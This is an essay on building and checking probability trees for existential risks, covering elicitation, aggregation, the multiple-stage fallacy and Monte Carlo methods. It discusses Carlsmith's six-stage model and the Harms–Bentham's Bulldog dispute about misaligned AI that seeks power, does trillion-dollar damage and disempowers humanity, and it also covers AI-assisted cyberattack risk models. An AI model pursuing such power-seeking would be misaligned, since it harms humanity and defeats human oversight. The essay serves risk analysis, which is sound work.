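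Other checks compare questions of different scope. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warn against rating a war somewhere as less likely than a war in one region, or a war within three years as less likely than a war within one year. They consider such checks especially valuable for extreme events, where nobody can measure accuracy soon and even careful people give erratic answers. But numbers can pass these checks and still be wrong. In the example tree, halving P(X | F), P(X | not F) and P(X) together would leave the four numbers just as consistent.

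### Very small probabilities

Most people have little feel for the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Karger and colleagues add that people give too much weight to a tiny probability when a question draws attention to it, and may otherwise ignore it.

The wording of the question can matter even more. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, FRI gave people from the same sample ten comparison events, including a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

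The follow-up combined the odds format with examples, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from each. One example was a newborn's 1 in 10 million chance of becoming US president, which may well have pulled answers down. In the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader asked whether the 2% often quoted from AI experts could have been 1 in 50,000 if someone had asked them for odds. An FRI employee, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect among experts, who had mostly thought about the subject before, and among superforecasters (generalists with a proven record on short-range questions). That seems plausible, but the follow-up didn't test either group, and even an effect a thousand times smaller could matter.

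Comparison events should cover both sides of the plausible range. Someone can ask whether a catastrophe is more or less likely than five heads in a row (1 in 32), ten heads (about 1 in 1,000) or twenty (about 1 in a million). Asking for both a percentage and odds also helps. If the two answers differ by a factor of a hundred, the person doesn't have a stable estimate, and the branch needs a range at least that wide.

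According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), frequencies may be more useful than percentages for probabilities below 1%, where percentages need decimals. But people comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may think the second is more likely because 700 is bigger than 500. Giving both the same denominator avoids this, as in "200 in 100,000" and "143 in 100,000".

Relative risks are another way to avoid judging a tiny number directly. The builder estimates how many times as likely one event is as another, then multiplies that ratio by a better-supported figure. In the example tree, catastrophe is five times as likely if D arrives (10%) as if it doesn't (2%). Someone who finds "five times" too low has reason to revisit both numbers, even if neither looked wrong alone.

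Karger and colleagues propose three more remedies, which they present as plans rather than tested results. One is to fix the probability and ask for the outcome, for example "What death toll has only a 0.1% chance?" Another is to use a tree, because a 1 in 1,000 event may break down into three forks of 1 in 10 each, which are easier to think about.

The third is to score forecasters with a logarithmic rule, which takes the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Suppose an event occurs that one person gave a 1% chance and another gave 0.01%. Their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2, so the second person does much worse, and anyone who said the event was impossible scores minus infinity. The Brier score, a common alternative based on squared errors, gives the two people almost the same result: 1.96 and 2.00, in the version that runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst).

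### Combining several people's figures

People in a group should write down their estimates before they talk. Karger and colleagues found that even teams of superforecasters struggled to prevent too much conformity. Delphi methods deal with this by collecting estimates in rounds, and the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a version with a discussion in the middle:

1. Each expert estimates alone.
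2. The group discusses the first estimates and the reasons for them.
3. Each expert revises their own estimates.
4. The organisers combine the second set.

Under the protocol, the expert gives four things for each number: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Giving all four is meant to reduce overconfidence.

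The organisers then need a rule for combining the estimates into one. They can use the median (the middle estimate), the mean (the ordinary average) or the geometric mean of odds. To calculate the geometric mean of odds, they convert each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiply the odds together, take the nth root, where n is the number of people, and convert the result back into a probability.

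Three Samotsvety forecasters gave 10%, 2% and 0.8% for an unintentional biological or chemical disaster, such as contaminated food or a failed drug. Their odds are 0.111, 0.0204 and 0.0081. The cube root of the product is 0.0263, and 0.0263 / 1.0263 is 2.6%. (Samotsvety's summary table lists 2.4%, but the three figures give 2.6%.) The other rules give different answers, and the gap can be huge:

| Hazard | Individual estimates | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
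|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintentional biological or chemical disaster | 10%, 2%, 0.8% | 2% | 4.3% | 2.6% |
| AI | 40%, 35%, 16%, 10%, 2%, 1% | 13% | 17% | 9.7% |
| Alien invasion | 0.1%, 0.0001%, 0.00000025% | 0.0001% | 0.033% | 0.00014% |

The median ignores how extreme the outliers are. That protects against a careless answer but also discards a well-founded warning from one forecaster. The mean makes sense if one of the forecasters is right and nobody knows which, because it is then what the law of total probability gives with equal weights. High estimates dominate the mean, which with three forecasters can't fall below a third of the highest estimate.

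The geometric mean of odds compares estimates by their ratios, so the difference between 0.01% and 0.1% counts about as much as the difference between 1% and 10%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the same kind of pooling for extreme weather, where users need to distinguish very unlikely events from somewhat unlikely ones. But one very low estimate can almost override the rest, and a single zero makes the combined figure zero.

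For a tree about existential risk, the geometric mean is reasonable when forecasters share a model of the problem but read the evidence differently. The arithmetic mean is safer when they disagree about the model itself. For example, if there is a one-in-three chance that the forecaster who gave alien invasion 0.1% has the right model, the risk is at least 0.033%, whatever the other two think. The builder should show the individual estimates next to the combined figure, whichever mean they use.

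Averaging each branch separately can also distort the result. Suppose Ana gives P(F) as 0.4 and P(X | F) as 0.9, while Ben gives 0.02 and 0.1. Averaging each branch and then multiplying gives 0.21 × 0.5 = 0.105. But Ana's complete path has a probability of 0.36 and Ben's 0.002, and those average 0.181. The first method doesn't account for the fact that Ana, who thinks failure is more likely, also thinks it is more likely to be disastrous. Murray, Barrett and colleagues avoid this by taking all the inputs for each run of their simulation from one expert, with every expert equally likely to be chosen.

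### Tying numbers to past incidents

Nuclear war has a longer historical record than most existential risks. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, set out 14 scenarios in two main groups. In one, a state decides to strike first, perhaps as a war or crisis escalates. In the other, it strikes because it wrongly believes it is already under attack. They also compiled 60 historical incidents and matched them to the scenarios. One of these is the Second World War, the only actual nuclear war.

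That leaves 59 incidents between 1945 and 2018, or about 0.8 a year. Multiplying that rate by the chance that an incident leads to nuclear war gives the yearly rate of nuclear wars, λ. The chance of at least one over t years is then:

P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−λt)

With an invented chance of 1 in 1,000 per incident, the risk over a century is about 8%, and with 1 in 100 it is about 55%. The number of incidents is the same in both cases, so the result depends almost entirely on how close a typical incident came.

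Experts disagree about how close some past incidents came to nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis, US forces dropped depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In some accounts, the commander ordered his crew to ready the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In others, the submarine never came close to firing. Rethink Priorities describes a 1960 alarm in which early warning systems reported Soviet missiles with "99.9% certainty" when they had detected the rising moon. The alarm could count as a near miss, or as evidence that officers catch false alarms.

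Because of this dispute, Baum and colleagues didn't publish a probability. They thought an estimate would require a lot of guesswork and would probably be quite wrong. But in *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War* (2018), Baum says risk estimates should arguably be central to decisions such as whether to keep missiles on high alert, because these decisions trade one risk against another. High alert may deter an attack, but it also makes an accidental launch more likely. Even without numbers, someone building a tree can use the model to see which branches to include and which conditional probability needs the most work.

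### Tying numbers to test scores

There are few past AI disasters to count, but many test results. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats a capability score as an input to a risk model. A score alone leaves out who would misuse the system, whom they would attack and how the attack would cause harm.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues show how to add those parts for cyberattacks. They calculate expected yearly damage roughly like this:

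damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the conditional probabilities of its steps. The first estimate of every factor assumes no AI and uses base rates, incident reports and case studies. With invented numbers, 10 attackers who each make 20 attempts a year, with a 5% success rate and $1 million of damage per success, would cause $10 million of damage a year. If AI doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 8%, the total becomes $32 million.

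To estimate the effect of AI, they take a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), rank its tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each one, they ask experts how likely a criminal group with full access to an AI model would be to complete this step of the attack if that task were the hardest the model could reliably solve. The answers form a curve relating test performance to the probability of success. When a new model comes out, they can use its score to read a new estimate for the branch off the curve, without interviewing the experts again.

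*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this to nine attack scenarios. In seven of them, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems at the time than without AI. Nine cybersecurity experts completed the two-round process for one scenario. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their estimates of AI's effect diverged more as the benchmark tasks got harder. The team also used AI models to simulate the experts, which produced lower total risk estimates with less uncertainty. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

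The process can also take experts up to a month of part-time work per scenario, and few people know both AI and the field it threatens.

### Where the evidence runs out

Once a model can solve every task in a benchmark, its score can't distinguish it from a much stronger model, so experts have to guess the rest of the curve. Murray, Barrett and colleagues also admit that their choice of scenarios favours attacks that have been common in the past. They think this may be acceptable because they look only 12 months ahead, but that reason doesn't apply to a tree that covers a century. They expect their method to underestimate risks dominated by rare, enormous losses, and recommend modelling those separately.

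Base rates are usually available only for the early steps of a path. Samotsvety used history to estimate a roughly 4% to 11% chance per decade of an 1859-sized solar storm. For the chance that such a storm would kill a million people, they considered values from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. Better storm records would barely help, because nearly all of the uncertainty is about how deadly the storm would be.

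A million deaths in a year is also very far from extinction. Samotsvety put the chance of a volcanic eruption that deadly at about 1% per decade, while Ord's figure for existential catastrophe from a supervolcano works out to about 0.001% per decade. The thousandfold gap is partly because Ord's figure concerns much larger, rarer eruptions, but there is no base rate for how often a disaster on that scale would wipe out humanity.

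Anyone building a tree should therefore label each number as counted from past cases, inferred from an indicator such as a benchmark, or based on judgment alone. In the example tree, past technologies can inform the 20% chance that safeguards fail. No past cases exist for the 50% chance of catastrophe after they fail, and five sixths of the total risk depends on that number.

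## Whether multiplying many stages gives too low an answer

The path to catastrophe through D in the example tree multiplies only three probabilities. Many published trees multiply five or six, and every extra stage makes the answer smaller. Some critics think nobody should use long chains because their answers are so reliably too low. They have argued mostly about AI risk trees, and about one in particular.

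### Carlsmith's six stages

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI would take power from humans and thereby cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on existential risk. His tree concerns "APS systems", which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power (such as science, hacking or military strategy), make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would let them do. "Aligned" here means that a system doesn't seek power in ways nobody intended.

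| Stage, by 2070 | Probability, given the stages above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
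| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The drop from one running product to the next shows how much each stage contributed to the other 95%. The chance that nobody could build APS systems by 2070 contributed 35 percentage points, the chance that incentives to build them would be weak contributed 13, and the chance that alignment wouldn't be so hard contributed 31. The last three stages contributed only 16 points between them, because the first three had already removed about four fifths of the probability.

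In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. He did not change the six figures, so the 5% is his estimate from 2021.

He didn't put much weight on it even then. When he tried low and high figures for the stages, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He warned that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case adding premises lowers the answer regardless of their content. He also called the total a lower bound, because AI could take power without all six premises being true. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive to do so. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

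He also had doubts in the opposite direction. The whole story felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and most of the people he discussed it with were already worried about AI.

Carlsmith redid the estimate with three stages to see whether the number of stages mattered. He gave 65% for APS systems being possible, 35% for alignment being much harder, and 20% for misaligned systems then causing the catastrophe, which multiply to 4.6%. This estimate should be at least as high as the six-stage one, since it also covers futures without strong incentives. It is slightly lower, but the difference is too small to matter. The check is weak, though, because Carlsmith was already used to thinking in six stages and was trying to make his versions agree.

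### If the first two stages have already happened

Someone who thinks that the first two stages have happened can replace both figures with 1:

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.099

The answer of about 10% resembles Carlsmith's 2022 figure only by coincidence. His figure still allowed for the possibility that APS systems wouldn't arrive by 2070.

Whether the stages have happened is a matter of judgement. By late 2026 AI agents were carrying out long plans and companies were spending heavily to improve them, so it looks as if both stages have happened. But Carlsmith's definition of APS systems also requires that they understand power and outperform humans at tasks that bring it, and people can disagree about whether the same agents qualify. The second stage can also be read in different ways. One critic mocked the 80% as the chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. A defender of the wording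 replied that "strong incentives" and "APS systems" were both narrower than that. The defender would still go no higher than 90% or 95%, because some slightly different kind of AI might prove more useful.

This disagreement makes little difference to the total. Someone who is 90% sure that both stages have happened, and ignores the remaining 10%, gets 8.9% instead of 9.9%.

The later figures matter more and should also change. Carlsmith's 40% for the third stage took into account that alignment research could make a lot of progress in 50 years. If APS systems arrived by 2026, researchers had about five years, though they can now test real systems and might find alignment easier than he feared. An early arrival also leaves more than four decades for the fourth and fifth stages to happen before the deadline. The fourth figure also depends on how people respond to early accidents. Carlsmith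 expected a good number of these "warning shots" before any trillion-dollar disaster, so a strong response to the first ones would be a reason to lower the figure, and a feeble one would be a reason to raise it.

Raising the third, fourth and fifth figures by ten percentage points each gives 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.95, or about 18%. Lowering each by ten gives about 5%. So the 10% is what Carlsmith's 2021 views imply once two questions have been answered, not an estimate based on 2026 evidence.

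### The multiple-stage fallacy

The worry about the number of premises is older than Carlsmith's tree. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, named it the "multiple-stage fallacy" in 2016. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of whether Donald Trump would win the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while the odds on prediction markets were 74%.

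Yudkowsky blamed three mistakes:

1. People multiply probabilities that don't really assume the earlier stages. Silver was probably picturing the Trump of 2015, when he should have pictured a candidate who had already won again and again. Even people who know the rule update too little, because an imagined surprise moves them less than a real one.
2. People forget other routes to the outcome, so they treat stages as necessary when they aren't.
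3. People avoid probabilities near 0 or 1. The markets' 74% needed something like 90% for one stage and 80% for the next, which would have sounded overconfident to anyone who had read about overconfidence. A motivated sceptic can exploit this by listing more stages.

One failed forecast is weak evidence against a method, and the comparison is a little unfair to Silver. In 2015 he had to average over every way Trump might get through four stages, including narrowly, while traders in 2016 knew how Trump had actually got through them. Part of the gap between 25% and 74% therefore comes from information that nobody had when Silver wrote.

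Still, the arithmetic behind the third mistake is striking. This is the total when every stage gets the same probability:

| Probability per stage | 3 stages | 6 stages | 12 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 22% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| 0.8 | 51% | 26% | 6.9% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 53% | 28% |
| 0.95 | 86% | 74% | 54% |

"Probably" could mean either 0.6 or 0.8, but multiplying each over six stages gives answers that differ by more than a factor of five. Someone who thinks the outcome is 50% likely has to assign an average of 89% per stage if there are six stages, and 97% if there are twenty-four.

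Avoiding extreme numbers pushes the total down when the correct figures are high, but it can push the total up when some of them are very low. Suppose a chain has four stages that deserve 95% and two that deserve 2%. The correct total is about 0.03%. An estimator who avoids extremes and writes 80% and 20% instead gets 1.6%, which is about fifty times too high. This habit therefore produces false alarms about outcomes that require a couple of very unlikely events.

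### The case for multiplying anyway

Yudkowsky's harshest criticism was of the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman answered each charge in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). His probability for each stage did assume that the earlier stages had succeeded, as he had explained in a footnote. For instance, he gave a low chance that simulating a frozen brain would be too expensive, because a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He had also looked for other routes, and gave the best one, physically reviving the body, less than a 0.1% chance. Nor was he a motivated sceptic, since he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would make him sign up.

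He conceded two points. His first version had so many catch-all entries for "other" failures that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, which he later corrected. He also agreed that it is really hard to imagine having watched A, B and C happen and judge how likely D would then seem.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed how hard it is to estimate each probability on the assumption that the earlier stages succeeded. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that a person would be successfully frozen and kept frozen. If that did happen, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a big, successful industry, and in that world somebody would also be much more likely to develop a way to revive people. Kaufman had around 30 probabilities, and he could hardly have traced explanations like this through all of them.

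Kaufman's evidence for multiplying stages was the conversion funnel, which businesses use to predict what share of people will become customers. They estimate the share that gets through each step and multiply these shares together. He reports that this works much better than guessing the final share directly. But a business can watch thousands of people go through each step, and there is no such data for a tree of existential risk. The funnel shows that multiplication is sound when the inputs are good, which was not really in dispute.

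The chain rule holds for any set of events, however closely they depend on each other. If a box of ten batteries from one batch is equally likely to be all good or all dead, the chance that all ten work is 1/2. The chain rule gives the same answer, because the first battery works with probability 1/2, and once it does, the probability for each of the others is 1. Multiplying ten halves would give about 1 in 1,000, because it ignores this dependence. So the mistakes that Yudkowsky describes are all about which numbers to put in or which stages are necessary.

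The word "fallacy" hides this. Another commenter complained that it lets people dismiss an estimate by pointing at its stages, without finding an error in it. This fairly describes how Yudkowsky treated Kaufman. He asserted that Kaufman had made the first two mistakes "at great length" but did not say where.

### When a long list makes the answer too high

Someone who wants an event to look likely can do the reverse, listing many ways for it to happen and giving each a modest probability. Twenty independent routes to disaster at 5% each give a total of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Most people have little feel for small probabilities, so 5% seems cautious to them, but if the right figure for each route is 0.5%, the total is under 10%.

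People seldom write such a sum down. More often they say that there are many ways for things to go wrong, which leaves the listener feeling that the total must be large. Kaufman gives a small example in which someone might put the chance that "we go to war" at 50%, then give 50% for war with Russia and 50% for war with China. Unless the two wars would always happen together, the last two figures imply a chance of war above 50%, and an opponent can use them to press the person to raise the first estimate.

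Multiplying many stages can also make a risk look too high, if the stages are things that must go right. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a deliberately silly example. To survive the next hundred years of superintelligent AI, humanity has to survive 2026, then 2027, and so on. If the chance of surviving each year is 99%, which sounds reasonable, the chance of disaster over the century is 63%. If it is 99.9%, the chance of disaster is less than 10%. Nobody can tell whether the right figure for a year like 2093 is 99% or 99.9%, yet the answer depends on it.

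This bears on a complaint from some of Carlsmith's reviewers that his tree lists what must happen for AI to defeat humanity when it should list what must happen for humanity to be safe. A commenter on Harms's essay, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, used elementary logic to argue the opposite, that if disaster needs A and B and C, then avoiding any one of them is enough for safety. That is correct if disaster has only one route. If there are two, safety requires blocking both, though each can be blocked at any of several points. A tree therefore needs "and" junctions for the steps within a route and "or" junctions for alternative routes, and its builder can't work out the number of routes from logic alone.

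### What Carlsmith's reviewers show

Open Philanthropy collected about a dozen reviews of Carlsmith's tree, and many of the reviewers gave their own figures. The highest came from Nate Soares of MIRI. He put 85% on the first stage, 95% on alignment being much harder, and 95% on catastrophe after that, for a total of about 77%. In 2023 a group of superforecasters went through the stages too:

| Stage | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
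|---|---|---|
| APS systems are possible | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall figure | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three stages and far more optimistic about the rest. Their total is low mainly because they gave the fifth stage 5%, so a reluctance to give high probabilities doesn't explain it. They may be wrong about that stage, but showing this would require arguing about whether AI could take power after a trillion-dollar disaster.

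Another analysis from 2023 looked for signs of the fallacy in the reviewers' figures. For each pair of stages, it measured whether reviewers who gave one a high probability also tended to give the other a high probability. Six stages make 15 pairs, and the correlation was positive in 13 of them. If a coin toss decided each sign, 13 or more would be positive about 0.4% of the time. The analyst concluded that people underestimate how closely the stages are connected.

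The analyst was also right to tell readers to put almost no trust in the coin-toss calculation. The same few people supplied the numbers for every pair, so the 15 results aren't independent. Soares hadn't given a separate figure for each stage, so the analyst split each of his 95% figures evenly among the stages it covered. This gave Soares 97% or 98% for five stages in a row, and one reviewer with such consistently high figures can make many of the correlations positive on his own.

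The main problem, which a bigger sample wouldn't fix, is that a correlation across reviewers doesn't show that one event makes another more likely, or that any single reviewer's total is too low. The correlation would appear if some reviewers were more pessimistic than others about everything, even if each had conditioned their estimates perfectly.

It does matter to someone who can't decide which reviewer to believe. Suppose an optimist gives each of six stages 30%, a pessimist gives each 80%, and a reader thinks they are equally likely to be right. Averaging stage by stage gives 0.55⁶, or 2.8%, but averaging the two complete paths, as with Ana and Ben earlier, gives 13%. Each stage that happens is evidence for the pessimist, so the reader's conditional probabilities should rise from 55% for the first stage to 66% for the second and almost 80% for the sixth. Using 55% for every stage is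 the first of the mistakes Yudkowsky describes.

Multiplying the six group figures in the superforecasters' table gives 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they reported overall. Combining individual forecasts separately at each stage could produce a gap like this.

The analyst had a better argument than the one about correlations. People usually estimate a risk because somebody else thinks it is high. Suppose one person calls the first three stages unlikely, a rival calls them likely, and all three happen. The first person should then start to trust the rival about the fourth, even without understanding the rival's reasons. Similarly, a trader who has lost money on three different stocks this week should hesitate before betting against the market on a fourth. The argument is sound as long as the rival gave the early stages higher probabilities. It doesn't apply to someone who agreed with the rival about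 those stages, as the superforecasters roughly did with Carlsmith, and disagrees only about the late ones.

### The dispute over 2.6%

A more recent quarrel concerns *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. Harms sets out the five ways of escape behind that number:

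| Way to avoid disaster | Chance that it works, if those above fail | Danger remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods in time | 70% | 8.1% |
| AI does something alarming and the world shuts it down | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI isn't able to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

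The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, because each figure explicitly assumed that the earlier escapes had failed. He thought Silver's case was different because Trump, having passed three stages, would very likely pass the rest, while a misaligned AI that had got past three of these obstacles would still face real ones. He also pointed out that people often make the opposite error of forgetting to multiply at all.

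Harms replied that calling the figures conditional doesn't make them so. His best evidence is that the blogger double-counts some reasons for hope. The second row is about training AI with human feedback, which rewards the answers that people prefer. The third row applies only if that has failed, yet the blogger's reasons for hope there include steering AI through reinforcement learning and training it in many environments, which are similar methods. Harms suggests merging the rows. Together they imply a 91% chance that somebody solves alignment, which a person might hesitate to give as a single estimate.

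A reader of *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* objected that the blogger was using "human feedback" as shorthand for all current alignment methods, and Harms accepted that he had read the term too narrowly. The broader reading weakens some of his criticism of the second row, but it makes the double counting worse because it leaves even fewer methods for the third row.

Harms also thinks that the fourth row combines several steps. The AI has to do something scary, people have to notice, they have to unite against it, they have to win, and they have to keep the technology banned more or less permanently. At 80% each, the chance of all five is 33%, well below the blogger's 60%. Harms objects to this kind of calculation elsewhere, and the same objection applies here, because a world frightened enough to unite and win is also more likely to keep a ban in place. The later figures should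 therefore probably be above 80%.

Using 33% in the fourth row raises the total from 2.6% to 4.4%. If correcting for the double counting lowers the third row from 70% to, say, 40% (an invented figure), the total becomes 5.2%. Both changes together make it 8.7%. That is a big change for a total stated to two significant digits, but it is still far from the book's conclusion. Reaching that conclusion requires rejecting the 70% for ordinary training, which is a disagreement about how AI systems learn. Harms calls this the hardest part of the dispute to settle.

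His point about other routes partly concerns what the 2.6% measures. He lists misuse by humans, gradual loss of control, and a single rogue system among many safe ones. The blogger had given misuse a separate 8% outside the tree, but the other two routes do seem to be missing.

Harms also argues that the first and fourth rows don't really count against the book, because its claim begins with "if" and its authors want a ban. If we assume somebody builds superintelligence, the blogger's figure rises to 2.9%. If we also assume nobody can shut it down, his remaining numbers give 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2%. Harms considers any estimate under 5%, once superintelligence exists, overconfident or uninformed, so the two men disagree less than their language suggests about what happens without a shutdown.

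The blogger's fallback is the weakest part of his case. He suggests that someone who finds the steps too hard to judge could put 50% on each of the five and would still get only 3%. But that person would get 25% from a tree with two steps and 0.1% from a tree with ten. When the figures reflect only ignorance, the answer depends on the number of steps. Harms would use just two stages: whether anyone builds superintelligence, and whether things turn out fine if they do. That removes the temptation to be modest at each of five steps, but it also brings back a danger that Carlsmith pointed out, that a short argument can hide how many separate things have to be true.

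### Telling a sound chain from a biased one

Estimating a branch both directly and stage by stage is also a good check on a chain. In the example tree, the chain implies a 10% chance of catastrophe once D arrives. If a direct estimate gives 25%, either the chain is too low or the direct estimate leaves out a condition, and the builder has to work out which.

Splitting a stage tests the same thing in reverse. Carlsmith's 65% for a trillion dollars of damage could be split into "misaligned systems seek power" and "the damage passes $1 trillion". The two new figures have to multiply to about 65%, as 90% and 72% do. Someone who writes 70% and 65% lowers the stage to 46%, and the whole estimate from 5.1% to 3.6%, despite having no new information about AI.

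Writing a sentence or two on why the earlier stages happened makes it easier to imagine that they did. If the later probabilities are the same as they would have been without this explanation, they probably aren't conditional. The explanation needn't always raise them, since an early disaster might frighten people into acting.

It also helps to list the reasons beside each figure and cross out any already used at an earlier stage. A reason for hope that has failed at one stage can't be used again at the next. Crossing out repeats would have removed several entries from the blogger's third row.

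Under the law of total probability, the estimate must also include the chance of catastrophe in futures that leave the chain. In Carlsmith's tree, 13% of futures leave at the second stage and 31% at the third. If 3% of those still ended in a catastrophe from power-seeking AI, they would add 0.4 and 0.9 percentage points, in line with the point or two that he allowed. If 20% did, they would add almost 9 points, more than the chain itself contributes.

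## Carrying uncertainty through to the final figure

The 6% from the example tree looks equally reliable whether its builder measured every branch or guessed them all. The builder estimated a 5% to 50% chance that safeguards fail, with a best guess of 20%. Only the 20% went into the calculation, so the final figure doesn't reflect that range.

Multiplying together the low ends of every branch's range, and then the high ends, usually gives a final range that is far too wide. That range would be right only if the builder had erred in the same direction on every branch. A better method also tracks how likely each combination of values is.

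### Drawing samples

The standard method is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer calculates the tree thousands of times with random inputs:

1. Choose a distribution for each branch, meaning a range of values and how likely each value is.
2. Draw one value from every distribution.
3. Multiply along the paths and add them up, as usual, to get one figure for the outcome.
4. Repeat many times and see how the figures spread out.

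A small version works by hand. Suppose the chance that safeguards fail is equally likely to be 2%, 20% or 38%, and the chance of catastrophe after a failure is equally likely to be 10%, 50% or 90%. The averages are still 20% and 50%, and the other branches stay as they were. P(X) then has nine possible values:

| | Catastrophe follows: 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safeguards fail: 2%** | 1.1% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
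| **20%** | 2.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| **38%** | 2.9% | 10.5% | 18.1% |

The mean of the nine products is still 6%, but the median is 2.9%, and five of the nine are below 3%. One low value makes the product small, so the product is large only when both values are high. Sampling shows this lopsided spread without changing the mean, as long as the branches vary independently.

If a computer drew 100 random cells from this table, their mean would typically differ from 6% by about half a percentage point. With 10,000 draws, it would differ by about a twentieth of a point. Extra draws reduce this sampling error but can't improve the ranges that the builder typed in.

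The shape of a distribution matters too, because two people who agree on both ends of a range can still differ by more than a factor of two on the mean. Suppose a branch's probability could lie anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. If every value is equally likely, the mean is about 5%. If the builder thinks 0.1–1% is as likely as 1–10%, a log-uniform distribution is the natural choice, and the mean is about 2.1%.

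### What a spread of probabilities means

When an input is a quantity in the world, such as the number of laboratories able to build D, its distribution describes the values it might take. A distribution over a degree of belief is harder to interpret, because a person who has to bet can use only one probability.

Suppose two balls each have a 10% chance of being dangerous. The first comes from one of two equally likely urns, where 9.9% and 10.1% of the balls are dangerous. The second has a 10% chance of coming from an urn where 99.1% are dangerous, and a 90% chance of coming from one where 0.1% are. For either ball, the fair price of a ticket that pays a dollar if it is dangerous is 10 cents. But learning which urn the ball came from barely changes the probability for the first ball, while it nearly settles whether the second is dangerous.

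A spread of probabilities therefore describes how far the builder's belief might move if they learned something specific, such as whether D is easy to copy. The spread has a clear meaning only if the builder can say what that something is.

The spread of several people's answers measures only how much they disagree. Ten experts might all say 50% because they think a coin toss will decide the matter, or because each is torn between a theory that implies 1% and one that implies 99%. The spread is zero in both cases, though the second group could learn a great deal from research.

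### When the uncertainties are linked

In the table of nine values, a high chance of failure was no more likely to go with a high chance of catastrophe than with a low one. Often the same unknown fact affects both. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds:

| | P(F given D) | P(X given F) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild world | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Severe world | 0.38 | 0.9 | 0.342 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.172 |

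As with Ana's and Ben's estimates, averaging before multiplying gives too low an answer: 0.10, when the average of the products is 0.172. The total risk is then 0.5 × 0.172 + 0.01 = 0.096, or 9.6%, compared with the original 6%. The general rule is:

average of (x × y) = average of x × average of y + covariance of x and y

Covariance measures how much two values rise and fall together, and here it is 0.072. It would be negative if the 38% chance of failure were paired with the 10% chance of catastrophe, and the 2% with the 90%. The average product would then be 0.028 and the total risk 2.4%.

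The same result follows from conditional probability. Failure is 19 times as likely in the severe world, so once the safeguards have failed, the chance of being in the severe world rises from 50% to 95%. The correct value for P(X | F) is therefore 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, and 0.2 × 0.86 = 0.172. A builder who had fully imagined the failure would have written 86%, and shouldn't add a correction for the link because that figure already includes it.

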